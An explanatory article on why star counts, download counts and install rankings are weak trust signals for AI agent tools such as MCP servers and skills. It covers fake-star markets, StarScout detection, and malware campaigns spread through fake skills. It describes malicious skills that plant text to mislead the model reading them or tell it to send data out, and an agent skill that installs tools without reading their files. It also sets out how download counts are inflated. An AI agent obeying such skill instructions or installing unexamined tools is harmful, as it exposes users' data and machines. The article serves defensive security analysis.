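# Stars, download counts and rankings as trust signals for AI agent tools

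## What popularity numbers are and why they are read as signs of safety

An agent tool is software that an AI agent can call or load to do things such as query a database, read a calendar or put a website online. The agent is a language model inside a program that runs the commands the model generates. Almost anyone can publish an agent tool, and catalogues of these tools commonly show a popularity number (a star count, download count or rank) beside each name. People who choose a tool, and agents that choose on their behalf, often take a high count or rank as a sign that the tool is safe to install.

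Many agent tools are MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its *Specification* (2025) describes it as a standardized way to connect language-model applications with outside data and tools. An MCP server is the program that provides those data and tools. It may run on a company's computers or on the user's own machine, where it might, for example, give an agent access to local files (Model Context Protocol documentation).

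A skill is simpler, defined on the website of the open Agent Skills format as a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The agent at first loads only the skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the scripts if needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) warns that a malicious skill may direct the model to send private data out, and recommends reading every bundled file before installing a skill from a less trusted source.

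Users and agents find tools in registries. Some registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, host code packages. The official MCP Registry holds only descriptions that point to packages or remote servers. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name, but leaves code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) disclaim any guarantee of safety, urge users to evaluate each server, and mention that other registries might add the star count of a server's repository. So a marketplace may show a star count beside a server whose code the official registry has never examined.

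### The same choice, by a user and by an agent

Suppose a developer wants an agent to speed up a slow website. The developer searches skills.sh, which Vercel, a cloud company, describes in *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* as a directory and leaderboard for skills. Two results have nearly the same description, but one shows 185,000 installs and the other shows 40. The site's *Documentation* encourages users to review a skill before installing it and says the site cannot guarantee the security of every listing. But reviewing a skill means opening its folder and reading the instructions and code, while the install counts are already on the screen, so the developer picks the popular one.

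The developer could also hand the search to the agent. Vercel Labs publishes a skill for this called find-skills, and the copy listed on Claude Marketplaces, an independent directory, shows 4.1 million installs (*Find Skills*). Under the skill's instructions, the agent first checks the leaderboard, described there as a source of "battle-tested options", and runs a keyword search if it finds nothing suitable. To verify quality, the agent should prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs and be cautious below 100, favour official sources such as Anthropic and Microsoft, and be sceptical of any skill whose repository has fewer than 100 stars. If the user agrees, the agent can install the skill with a flag that skips the confirmation prompts. None of the steps has the agent open the skill's files.

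The skill lists its checks on installs, reputation and stars under the heading of quality. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *find-skills* (2026), a security audit on skills.sh, rates the skill safe and counts the same checks among its "strong safety guidelines", so it treats popularity as evidence of safety.

### What each number records

A star is a click by one account on one repository, the folder where a project keeps its code on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing software. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* gives two purposes for it: finding a project again later and showing appreciation to its maintainer. A person can do either without running the software or reading its code. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Tulio Valente, 2018) found that developers give stars mainly for these two purposes, but that three out of four developers check the count before using or contributing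 to a project.

A download count is the number of times a registry has sent out a package file. According to npm's 2014 post *numeric precision matters*, the count at the time included downloads by automated build servers, mirrors that copy the whole registry, and robots that fetch every package for analysis. The count also misses some real use, such as reinstalls from a copy on the user's own machine. Skill directories often count installs instead. On skills.sh, the figure comes from anonymous reports sent by the site's installer. OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the guide to a registry of skills and plugins for the OpenClaw agent, describes a similar report that the installer may send when the user is logged in. The user can turn this reporting off.

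A ranking is an order that a registry computes, often from these same counts. Installs determine the leaderboard on skills.sh, and many of GitHub's rankings depend on stars. In ClawHub's spring 2026 documentation, OpenClaw wrote that the registry tracked stars and downloads "to improve ranking and visibility". A tool near the top of a list gets more views, and probably more installs, which help to keep it there. Someone who sees that a tool has a high install count and a high place on a leaderboard based on installs is therefore seeing the same evidence twice.

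Whoever chooses a tool may take popularity numbers to show four different things: attention (people have noticed the tool), use (people run it), quality (it does its job well) and safety (it does not harm the person who installs it, whether by design or through a security hole). Stars come closest to measuring attention, and downloads come closer to measuring use. Even inferring use from attention is uncertain. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which stars correlated only moderately with actual usage.

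Heavy use is some evidence that a tool works well, because people tend to abandon tools that work badly. It is much weaker evidence that a tool is safe. If a skill formats documents perfectly while copying users' passwords to a stranger, its users see no reason to stop using it, and its install count will keep rising until somebody inspects the code or traces a theft back to it. A vulnerability in a tool built in good faith is just as hard to notice before an attacker exploits it.

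### Why choosers rely on them anyway

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) point out in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* that inspecting code for safety takes time and skill, and that most developers don't have enough of either to do it for every package they adopt. This is the main reason they read popularity numbers as signs of safety. Other people's choices are easy to see and seem informative, and psychologists call relying on them social proof. Shen and colleagues give the example of a car buyer who looks over the office parking lot to learn what a good car is.

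The cars in the parking lot reflect a good deal of research if each colleague studied the options independently, but little more than the judgment of the first few buyers if most colleagues also copied what they saw there. Install counts have the same weakness. A rule that steers every agent towards skills with 1,000 installs makes it worse, because each install under the rule raises the count without anyone having examined the skill.

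Theory does not settle how much developers rely on popularity numbers. Shen and colleagues use the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological model of persuasion in which people judge something on its merits if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as popularity. Developers are motivated, because a bad package breaks their own software, and they can check its documentation and how active its maintainers are. But it is hard to judge whether a package is safe without reading its code, and developers under time pressure may rely on the number instead. Anchoring may also play a part, since someone who distrusts stars may still see 500 differently from 5. In the team's field experiments, modestly inflating the counts had no detectable effect on later downloads.

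An agent has less reason than a person to rely on popularity numbers to save time, since a language model can read a short skill in seconds. But a malicious skill may contain text written to mislead a model, and that text can take effect as soon as the model reads it. An agent that checks only the popularity numbers avoids this risk but learns nothing about the skill's contents.

### When a signal carries information

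In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) explains when a visible attribute can indicate a hidden one. His example is an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can observe their education. Spence argues that education separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it is easier for the more productive ones to acquire.

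For example, suppose one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y*, in money and effort, but costs a more productive worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets *y*\* is left with 2 − *y*\*, and so does better without education if *y*\* is greater than 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − *y*\*/2, and so gains from education if *y*\* is less than 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive proves correct. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, and it distinguishes the two groups only because it costs them different amounts.

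If education instead costs both groups *y*, everyone compares 2 − *y*\* with 1. Everyone then reaches a bar below 1 and nobody reaches a bar above it, so no bar separates the groups. Bought stars fit this case because a seller charges an honest author and a thief the same price, which can be as little as ten cents a star. The thief may even be willing to pay more, if one stolen password is worth more than an honest author can earn from a free tool.

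A useful tool attracts stars from real interest more easily than a useless one, so these stars can meet Spence's condition for a signal of usefulness. That does not make them a signal of safety, because a capable attacker can also write a useful tool. Spence notes that an attribute may be informative for some jobs and not for others, because it can be easier to acquire for people with one ability but not for people with another.

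Unlike the employer in Spence's hiring model, who eventually learns how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken belief about education, a user whose tool secretly copied a password may never connect the loss with the tool. A mistaken belief that stars indicate safety can therefore last a long time.

A signal can also lose its value because people use it. The study by He et al. opens with psychologist Donald Campbell's law: the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, a school programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to test items.

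Something similar happened to stars. People had little reason to buy them when they were only bookmarks, but a market appeared once developers chose software by its stars and investors used them to judge young companies. A published rule such as "at least 100 stars" also gives an attacker a precise target. He et al. describe a repository whose code stole cryptocurrency. It had 111 stars, of which they suspect at least 109 were fake, and would have met the star threshold in find-skills.

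### Putting a value on a trust signal

A trust signal is any visible fact that a chooser treats as evidence that a tool is safe. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is:

P(signal | safe) / P(signal | malicious)

The ratio divides the share of safe tools that show the signal by the share of malicious tools that show it. A ratio above 1 means the signal is evidence of safety, and a larger ratio means stronger evidence. A ratio of 1 means the signal is uninformative, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence of danger. Multiplying the odds that a tool is safe before seeing the signal by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

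In this invented example, a registry lists 10,000 tools, of which 9,900 are safe and 100 are malicious. The trust signal is having at least 500 stars. When no attackers buy stars, 10% of the safe tools and 1% of the malicious tools have that many. Half of the attackers then start buying stars.

| Invented case | Safe tools with 500 stars | Malicious tools with 500 stars | Likelihood ratio | Malicious share of tools with 500 stars |
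|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker buys stars | 990 | 1 | 10% / 1% = 10 | 0.1% |
| Half of attackers buy 500 stars | 990 | about 50 | 10% / 50% = 0.2 | 4.8% |

A tool picked at random from this registry has a 1% chance of being malicious. If nobody buys stars, picking only among tools with at least 500 stars cuts that risk to about a tenth. If half of the attackers buy enough stars to reach 500, the same rule raises the risk to almost five times that of a random pick. A user would then be safer choosing among tools with fewer than 500 stars, about 0.6% of which are malicious. The safe tools and their star counts are the same in both rows.

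With these figures, the ratio falls to 1, and stars stop being evidence of safety, when only about one attacker in eleven buys them. Raising the threshold from 500 to 5,000 stars does not necessarily fix this, because fewer safe tools will reach it, while attackers can buy more stars. The ratio improves only if the extra cost deters a larger proportion of attackers than the proportion of safe tools that the higher threshold excludes.

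## Fake stars: how they are sold, detected and counted

Whether a star count is evidence of safety depends on how many attackers buy stars, which in turn depends on what stars cost and how often buyers get caught. Stars are cheap. In July 2024, He and colleagues searched Google for places to buy GitHub stars and listed seven sellers, charging from $0.10 to $1.62 a star. Most had a minimum order of 50 or 100 stars, though one would sell as few as 20. One promised instant delivery and three promised delivery within hours. At the lowest price, it would cost $10 to meet the 100-star threshold in the find-skills instructions.

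Sellers also work through messaging apps and Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and some offer stars and whole GitHub accounts on the dark web. Developers can also get stars without buying them, by starring one another's repositories through exchange platforms such as GitStar or chat groups with the same purpose. A project can also reward the public directly for stars. In 2021 OceanBase, a database project linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, offered gifts to people who starred it, and its chief technology officer apologised after the offer caused a controversy.

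GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies prohibit inauthentic interactions, rank abuse and activity done for a reward, so selling, swapping and rewarding stars all break the rules. He and colleagues call all such stars fake because they do not come from people who appreciated the repository, used it or wanted to find it again. This definition covers very different accounts. A seller may control a stock of bots, members of an exchange are often developers with their own projects, and someone who stars a repository to get a free T-shirt may be an ordinary user who also likes it. A program that looks for bot-like behaviour will find the seller's stars more easily than those given for a T-shirt.

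Start-ups, and occasionally large companies, buy stars to make an open-source product look successful to investors and managers. Some job applicants buy them to improve the GitHub profile they show to employers. Criminals buy them to make people trust a repository that contains malware. A criminal can succeed within days if a few visitors run the malware before GitHub removes it. A start-up needs its visitors to stay, but He and colleagues found that bought stars bring little new attention, and only for about two months.

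### Patterns that sellers find hard to avoid

An earlier team led by Kun Du used decoys to collect 1,023 accounts from the star market and trained a classifier on them. The classifier flagged 63,872 more suspected accounts from 2015 to 2019. Such a classifier can stop working when sellers change how their accounts behave. StarScout, the detection program that He and colleagues built, instead looks for patterns that result from the business of selling stars. It uses data from GHArchive, a public record of GitHub activity that by January 2025 covered 63.9 million users, 331 million repositories and 326 million stars.

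A seller who has promised 100 stars by the end of the week can register new accounts and abandon them afterwards, or reuse accounts that have already starred repositories for other customers. Abandoned accounts have almost no history, while reused accounts repeatedly star the same repositories as each other.

StarScout looks for abandoned accounts using a low-activity signature, which matches any account that has starred exactly one repository and done at most one other thing on GitHub, in the same repository and on the same day, such as making a copy of it (a fork). Many genuine users also match, such as someone who signs up, stars a friend's project and never comes back. StarScout therefore ignores matching accounts unless the repository they starred has at least 50 suspect stars. He and colleagues chose 50 because it is often the smallest order that sellers accept.

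To find reused accounts, StarScout searches for a lockstep signature, in which the same group of accounts stars the same group of repositories within short periods. Let *U* be a group of accounts, *R* a group of repositories, and τ(*u*, *r*) the time at which account *u* starred repository *r*. The two groups are in lockstep if

|*U*| ≥ *n* and |*R*| ≥ *m*,

and if every repository *r* in *R* has a subgroup of accounts *U*ᵣ within *U*, and a starting time *t*ᵣ, such that

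|*U*ᵣ| ≥ ρ*n* and *t*ᵣ ≤ τ(*u*, *r*) ≤ *t*ᵣ + Δ*t* for every *u* in *U*ᵣ.

In words, a group must contain at least *n* accounts and *m* repositories, and each repository must have received stars from at least ρ*n* of those accounts within a period Δ*t*. This period can start at a different time for each repository, so the seller's customers need not have ordered in the same month. The fraction ρ allows for a seller who uses only some of the accounts for each order. If every account had to star every repository, the search would find very little, because such groups are rare in real data.

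This invented example uses *n* = 4, *m* = 3, ρ = 0.5 and Δ*t* = 30 days, so each repository needs stars from at least two of the four accounts within 30 days. The table shows the day each account starred each repository.

| Account | Repository X | Repository Y | Repository Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | day 3 | none | day 100 |
| B | day 5 | day 40 | none |
| C | none | day 41 | day 104 |
| D | day 6 | none | day 112 |

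X received three stars within three days, Y received two on consecutive days, and Z received three within twelve days. All three repositories pass, so the four accounts and three repositories are in lockstep, although no account starred all three. If C had starred Y on day 80, the two stars on Y would be 40 days apart and Y would fail. Only two repositories would then pass, one fewer than *m* requires, so StarScout would flag nothing.

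Four accounts could easily behave like this by chance, so StarScout's settings are much stricter. It looks for at least 50 accounts (*n* = 50) and 10 repositories (*m* = 10), where each repository gained stars from at least half of those accounts (ρ = 0.5), or 25, within 30 days (Δ*t* = 30 days). Fifty strangers with similar tastes might all star one fashionable project in the same month, but 25 or more of them are much less likely to do so for each of ten projects.

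No computer can check every possible combination of accounts and repositories in a record with 326 million stars, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook had deployed against fake Likes. CopyCatch starts from a seed repository, then repeatedly adjusts the time window and looks for the largest group of accounts and repositories in lockstep within it. It keeps the groups that are large enough. Because it improves each group step by step without trying all the alternatives, it can miss some groups. StarScout runs CopyCatch on six-month stretches of data that overlap by three months, so that a group active in June and July, for example, falls entirely within the stretch from April to September.

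Detection based on these signatures makes selling stars harder but not impossible. Earlier research on Facebook found that sellers of Likes could evade similar detection by imitating real users and not delivering in bursts. Sellers of stars could do the same by delivering more slowly, which makes buyers wait longer, or by using each account less often, which requires more accounts. The most expensive of the seven sellers quoted a delivery time of 7 to 30 days, perhaps because a gradual rise looks more natural than an overnight jump.

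### Separating customers from bystanders

A repository can receive fake stars that nobody ordered. Hao He and colleagues found small numbers of suspect stars on many very popular repositories, and infer that sellers have their accounts star well-known projects to look like ordinary users. If StarScout, their detection tool, flagged every repository with suspect stars, it would also cast suspicion on the owners of these projects.

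The last step, post-processing, tries to exclude them. StarScout keeps a repository only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspect stars and these made up more than half of its new stars. Suspect stars must also make up more than 10% of all the stars the repository has ever received. He et al. say a repository that meets these conditions has a fake star campaign.

StarScout doesn't report a project with 20,000 real stars and 600 fake ones, because the fake ones are only 3% of the total. But the same rule protects some buyers. The owner of a project with 10,000 real stars could buy 1,000 more without being reported, because the bought stars would be about 9% of the total. Someone with 60 real stars could buy 40 to reach the threshold of 100 in find-skills, and StarScout would ignore the purchase as too small. The program finds repositories that owe much of their apparent popularity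 to fake stars, but it is likely to miss those whose owners bought only a modest top-up.

### How far the detections can be trusted

Nobody outside GitHub can be certain whether a particular star is fake. Hao He and colleagues could have created known cases by buying stars for a test repository, but decided against it because the money would have gone to the sellers. Instead, they tested StarScout on data from the Stargazers Ghost Network, a malware campaign that the security company Check Point exposed in 2024. The data include 847 repositories with more than 50 stars each, given by 15,672 highly suspicious accounts. StarScout detected 688 of the repositories (81.23%) and 11,903 of the accounts (75.95%).

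So it missed about a fifth of the repositories in a large campaign whose operators reused their accounts heavily. It may well miss a larger share of the stars that developers swap in chat groups or that companies get in return for gifts, but He and colleagues had no comparable list of such cases to test it on.

The opposite error, flagging a repository whose stars are real, is harder to measure. He et al. counted how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. They reasoned that GitHub acts against fraud and malware, so a group with many real offenders should have more deletions than a random group. For comparison, they drew 10,000 random repositories with at least 50 stars and 10,000 accounts that had starred them.

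| Share deleted | Repositories, before post-processing | Repositories, after | Accounts, before post-processing | Accounts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-activity signature | 14.38% | 79.36% | 19.19% | 72.29% |
| Lockstep signature | 82.03% | 90.70% | 23.03% | 48.83% |
| All flagged | 70.05% | 90.42% | 18.77% | 57.07% |
| Random comparison | 5.03% | 5.03% | 3.54% | 3.54% |

After post-processing, 90.42% of the flagged repositories had disappeared, against 5.03% of the random ones. Without post-processing, the low-activity signature is weak evidence, since only 14.38% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared. Many of the rest may be projects that attract newcomers to GitHub.

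These figures allow a rough estimate of StarScout's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If wrongly flagged repositories disappear at the ordinary rate of 5.03%, about 90% of the flags must be correct to produce the overall rate of 90.42%, even if every correctly flagged repository disappeared. The same calculation gives at least 68% before post-processing. However, wrongly flagged repositories may disappear more often than ordinary ones. A page offering pirated software, for example, might have real stars from people who wanted the software, and GitHub might still delete it for copyright infringement. The high deletion rate is therefore strong evidence that most flagged repositories were not ordinary projects, but somewhat weaker evidence that someone faked their stars.

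The evidence on accounts is less clear. About half of the lockstep accounts in fake star campaigns still existed, and as a group they had been active for about as long as ordinary accounts. He et al. suggest that StarScout may be less accurate with sophisticated fake accounts, or that GitHub prioritizes removing malicious repositories. Of all the accounts in campaigns, 77.75% did almost nothing except give stars. Another 7.49% mainly starred and forked repositories, possibly because some sellers offer both. The remaining 14.76% also uploaded code and created repositories. Some of these seemed to upload filler to look genuine, and in other cases the researchers could not tell from the profile whether the account belonged to a real user.

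An honest project can also match the pattern. If a teacher asks a class of 60 to open GitHub accounts and star the course materials, and most students never use GitHub again, the materials could meet every threshold. Hao He and colleagues point out that even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, it would wrongly flag about 180 repositories. They therefore avoid naming repositories that aren't obviously malicious, and they don't consider StarScout's evidence enough on its own to justify taking a repository down. GitHub can check suspicions against information outsiders don't have, such as the accounts' IP addresses.

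### How many fake stars there are

The scan covered July 2019 to December 2024. Its results come in two sets, depending on whether they include the post-processing.

| | Suspected fake stars | Repositories | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-processing | 6.0 million | 26,254 | not given |
| After post-processing | 3.81 million | 18,617 | 301,000 |

The 18,617 repositories received 3.81 million of the 6.0 million suspected fake stars, or about 205 each. The study's introduction puts the 6.0 million total next to the repository count, so a reader may conclude that those repositories received all of them. The other 2.2 million stars still look suspicious, but they went to repositories that may have done nothing to get them, or arrived in months without a clear spike. The 6.0 million figure is therefore the better estimate of how many fake stars there are on GitHub, while 3.81 million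 is the better estimate of how many promoted a repository that probably sought them. The lockstep signature accounts for 4.93 million of the six million, and the low-activity signature for 1.06 million.

Fake star campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak in July 2024, StarScout linked 3,499 repositories to them, or 16.66% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. The share of stars is much smaller: over the whole period, the 3.81 million suspected fake stars make up little more than 1% of the 326 million in the data. The share of repositories is higher because sellers deal in batches of 50 or 100, so most of their customers gain at least 50 stars in a month, while very few honest projects do. Somebody browsing new projects with a few hundred stars is choosing from this group, so 16.66% is a better guide to their risk than 1%.

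Most of the campaigns did not reach the places where developers usually look for software. He et al. found only 78 of the 18,617 repositories (0.42%) in an archive of GitHub Trending, the page that lists projects currently attracting attention. The archive covers only five programming languages, so the real number is probably higher. In package registries such as PyPI and npm, 738 packages linked to 229 of the repositories (1.23%). About 70% of these packages had no other package in the registry depending on them. Socket, a security company that took part in the study, searched two million of its customers' software component inventories for the same repositories and raised alerts for 283.

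These figures are less reassuring for agent tools than for ordinary packages. A skill can be hosted in any GitHub repository, and a user can find it through a link, a search or an agent even if it never appears on GitHub Trending or in a package registry.

### What the stars promoted

For 83.90% of the repositories, less than ten days passed between the first and last recorded activity. GHArchive does not store the contents of repositories, so He and colleagues had to judge the deleted ones mainly by their names. The word "bot" occurred 1,071 times, "free" 856 times, "crack" 721 times and "adobe" 618 times, and there were hundreds of references to crypto wallets, game cheats and Roblox, an online gaming platform. The researchers infer that most were malware posing as pirated software, cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Names alone would not prove this, but repositories with similar names that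 were still online did contain malware.

The researchers could read the contents of the 1,783 repositories that were still available. They classified all those that had appeared on GitHub Trending or had links from packages, and a random sample of 299 of the others. In the sample, 31.1% were spam or phishing, which here means they tried to get visitors to download a suspicious file. Another 20.4% were tutorials or demonstrations, 15.1% were AI projects, 13.0% were tools or applications and 10.0% involved blockchains. Of the 78 repositories that had reached GitHub Trending, 25 were AI projects, the largest group. Many of these were code for academic papers or products of AI start-ups, so fake stars are common in AI even where nobody intends to harm the user.

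The researchers had a person and OpenAI's o3-mini model each classify the repositories. The two mostly agreed, but the model sometimes missed phishing repositories whose descriptions looked legitimate. An agent that judges a tool by its description could make the same mistake, although current models are much stronger than o3-mini.

One repository in the study had 197 suspected fake stars and at first looked like a machine-learning project. Six months after creating the repository, its owner added a link to malware. A user who inspected the files before then would have found nothing wrong, and by the time the link appeared the repository had a history and a star count. At least 175 of the suspected fake stars were still there a year later. In other cases, GitHub removed nearly all the fake stars from a malicious repository but left the repository online, perhaps because it handles fake accounts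 and malware separately. The researchers reported 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, and all of them were gone by August 2025.

### Campaigns in 2026

StarScout's data end in December 2024, weeks after Anthropic introduced MCP and before there were any skills to promote. No later study counts fake stars across all of GitHub, so the evidence for 2026 consists of individual campaigns that security companies have uncovered. These cases show attackers using fake stars on new targets and at a larger scale, but they cannot show whether fake stars have become more or less common since 2024.

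In one case from the first half of the year, attackers offered programs that supposedly predicted the outcome of online betting games. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* describes projects on GitHub and on SourceForge, another site for sharing software, with inflated stars, forks, ratings and downloads, probably from networks of fake accounts. A YouTube channel with AI-generated narrators advertised the programs. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the malware was a clipper, a program that watches for a copied cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the attacker's. A visitor who distrusted the stars and looked elsewhere could have found ratings, download figures and videos that all came from the same attackers.

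In November 2026, the security company AIR Security described TrojanPony, a campaign that used agent tools as bait. ThreatRoundup reports in *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) that an attacker had been publishing copies of popular skills for coding agents since July, some labelled as improved versions. The copies still did what the originals did, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026).

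Each copy included the genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, under a different name. When the updater starts, it loads a library file from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious file under the expected name. The malicious file makes Microsoft Defender, Windows' antivirus program, ignore certain folders, then installs MopsStealer, a trojan that fetches other components, including a password stealer. One of the fake skills ran the updater during installation, and another ran it every time the agent used the skill.

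On 26 November one of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it was shown as having passed three independent security audits. Users who looked beyond the popularity numbers would therefore have seen more reasons to install it. IT之家 adds that nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs.

AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware on that date. This is not the number of repositories with fake stars. According to IT之家, 413 of the 487 were forks of the malicious skills, 51 belonged to a fake PC version of GTA VI, 20 were a legitimate developer's repositories that the attacker had broken into, and 3 were fraudulent AI desktop applications. The forks stayed online after the account that first published the skills was gone.

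The researchers suspect that star counts were inflated for only five of the malicious repositories, to make them look more credible. Those five had 2,482 stars in total, an average of almost 500 each, but how many of the stars are fake is unknown. The attacker did not need to buy stars for the 20 hijacked repositories, because a stolen access token was enough to add the malware to projects that already had an audience. One of these projects had 3,300 stars.

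A few days later the security company JFrog reported a campaign with far more fake stars, which were also much easier to recognise. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that JFrog found 1,559 GitHub repositories advertising game cheats, bots and similar tools, and 3,501 pages linked to them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and applications. The repositories belonged to 1,557 accounts, all registered in mid-November. The attackers had these accounts star one another's repositories, which produced about 340,000 stars, or some 200 per repository. Buying that many at the market price of ten cents each would have cost $34,000.

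JFrog followed one lure all the way to the malware. A page for a supposed Roblox tool led to a GitHub repository and from there to an outside site, with instructions to paste a command into Windows or download a PIN-locked archive. The archive contained a program that collects browser passwords, cookies and gaming sessions. The site also displayed a badge for a clean result from 72 antivirus programs, with no report to support it. JFrog did not analyse every lure this way, and nobody knows how many people ran the malware.

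This network matches the lockstep signature almost perfectly. StarScout requires 50 accounts, 10 repositories and 25 shared stars per repository within 30 days, and this network had over 1,500 accounts, over 1,500 repositories and about 200 stars per repository within roughly two weeks. The low-activity signature would have missed it entirely, because each account gave around 200 stars. But He and colleagues designed StarScout to take in new data once a quarter, and these attackers worked much faster. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, dates the first traces to 25 November. Within days, GitHub removed a wave of about 500 repositories and their accounts. On the night of 29 to 30 November, the attackers put up the next wave in 11 hours, one repository every 30 seconds. By 2 December, Hugging Face had blocked the pages that JFrog had identified, but there was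 no confirmation that GitHub had removed all the new repositories.

People looking for AI software found the same kind of bait that weekend. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine repositories that new accounts published within two hours, under the names of real AI tools such as Upscayl and Langflow. The site's news monitor picked them up as trending on 30 November. They too sent visitors to an outside page with a command to paste or a PIN-locked archive, but this doesn't prove that the same attackers were responsible.

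InsiderLLM attributes the popularity of these nine repositories to bought stars, and lists hundreds of stars with no watchers as one warning sign. Watchers are accounts that have asked GitHub to notify them of changes to a repository, and a project with a real following usually has some. Comparing stars with watchers takes seconds and would have exposed all nine. The check will stop working if sellers start supplying watchers too, as some already seem to do with forks.

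## How download counts are recorded and inflated

Faking a download requires only a request for a file, not the GitHub account needed to fake a star. Many MCP servers are distributed as npm or PyPI packages, so their download counts have the same weaknesses as those of any other package.

### What npm and PyPI count

npm counts every package file it sends out, even if the same computer asked for the same file a minute earlier. In its 2014 post, npm gave two main reasons for not filtering out automated downloads. Filtering is hard to do accurately and needs constant attention, and some publishers want automated downloads in the count, because people often run testing and build tools on automated systems. The company advised readers to treat the numbers as a rough guide to popularity and not as a number of users.

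A mirror copies each version of a package once, usually on the day it comes out. A build server, which assembles and tests software automatically, usually keeps a copy of each package it has downloaded. But some builds run on disposable machines that start out empty, so each of these builds has to download all its packages again.

In this invented example, three npm packages have one version each. Packages A and B are old, so the public mirrors already have them, while C is new.

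| Package | What happens in one week | People using it | Downloads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One developer's project runs 40 builds a day for five days, each on three disposable machines | 1 | 600 |
| B | A company's internal mirror fetches the package once, and 500 employees install it from there | 500 | 1 |
| C | The author publishes the package, and 130 mirrors and scanners fetch it | 0 | 130 |

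A has the most downloads and B has the fewest. The package with no users has 130 times as many downloads as the one with 500 users, even though nobody has tried to deliberately inflate the counts.

Automated traffic distorts small counts the most. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of packages with names confusingly close to those of popular ones, found that most packages on npm and PyPI had fewer than 350 downloads a week. At that level, downloads by mirrors and bots can easily outnumber those by people.

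PyPI does not display download counts on its project pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that stored copies, mirrors and deliberate inflation make the counts highly inaccurate, and that a large number of downloads doesn't mean a project is good. PyPI instead publishes a record of every download in a public dataset. Each record includes the time, the package version and the name of the program that fetched the file. Other websites use these records to calculate download counts. PyPI Stats, for example, excludes downloads by four known mirror programs from its totals.

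For popular packages, this filter changes little. In an example from the guide, the testing tool pytest had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, and 24.3 million of them (93%) came from pip, the standard Python installer. *A surprising thing about PyPI's BigQuery data*, by the developer hugovk, reports that PyPI recorded 1.31 billion downloads on a single day in 2024, and that bandersnatch, the official mirroring program, made only 6.2 million of them (about 0.5%).

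*What I learned about PyPi from maintaining an Open-Source Package* reports 2,408 recorded downloads of a little-used package and attributes only 39 of them to pip, though the two figures may not cover the same period. Mirrors can inflate download counts, but according to PyPI Stats they also hide some use of popular packages, because people who install from a mirror never contact PyPI.

The filter works only on mirrors that identify themselves. Build servers commonly use pip, just as developers do, so PyPI Stats cannot easily tell the two apart. Deciding what counts as a mirror also takes judgment. PyPI Stats excludes Artifactory, which companies use to store packages, while Shen and colleagues count its downloads as human. In their field experiment on PyPI, they used a script to download packages in a way that also passed as human, and someone who wants to inflate a count can do the same.

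### Requesting the same file over and over

The simplest way to inflate a count is to request the same file repeatedly. Richardson (2021), in *How I exploited NPM downloads... and why you shouldn't trust them*, described using this method to collect over a million downloads in about a month, without spending any money, for a package with few or no users. According to *Download pumping*, a May 2026 post by Ron Popov, a researcher at the security company Tenable, nearly a million of those came in a single week. Tenable checked whether the method still worked, and requests from one office laptop gave a test package 17,000 downloads in about an hour. At that rate, the laptop would add nearly 2.9 million in a week.

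*How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) identifies free tools that automate download requests. It reports no sign that npm limits which downloads it counts, for example to one per internet address per day. According to the paper, stars are harder to fake because faking them requires a supply of accounts.

One reader of Richardson's post, Oscar Franco, objected that the demonstration did not make download counts untrustworthy, since it did not show that many publishers cheat. Another reader, Robert Myers, replied that a few cheating publishers are enough to cause harm. A developer looking for the popular package Express might find a fake called "exxpress" with 30 million downloads and install it with confidence.

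For safety, inflated counts matter most on malicious packages, and the best recent evidence suggests that only a small proportion of those have them. Researchers at Databricks, a data and AI company, examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 to October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had hijacked, and that these received more than 99% of the downloads. The roughly 5,000 packages that attackers had created themselves therefore received less than 1% in total.

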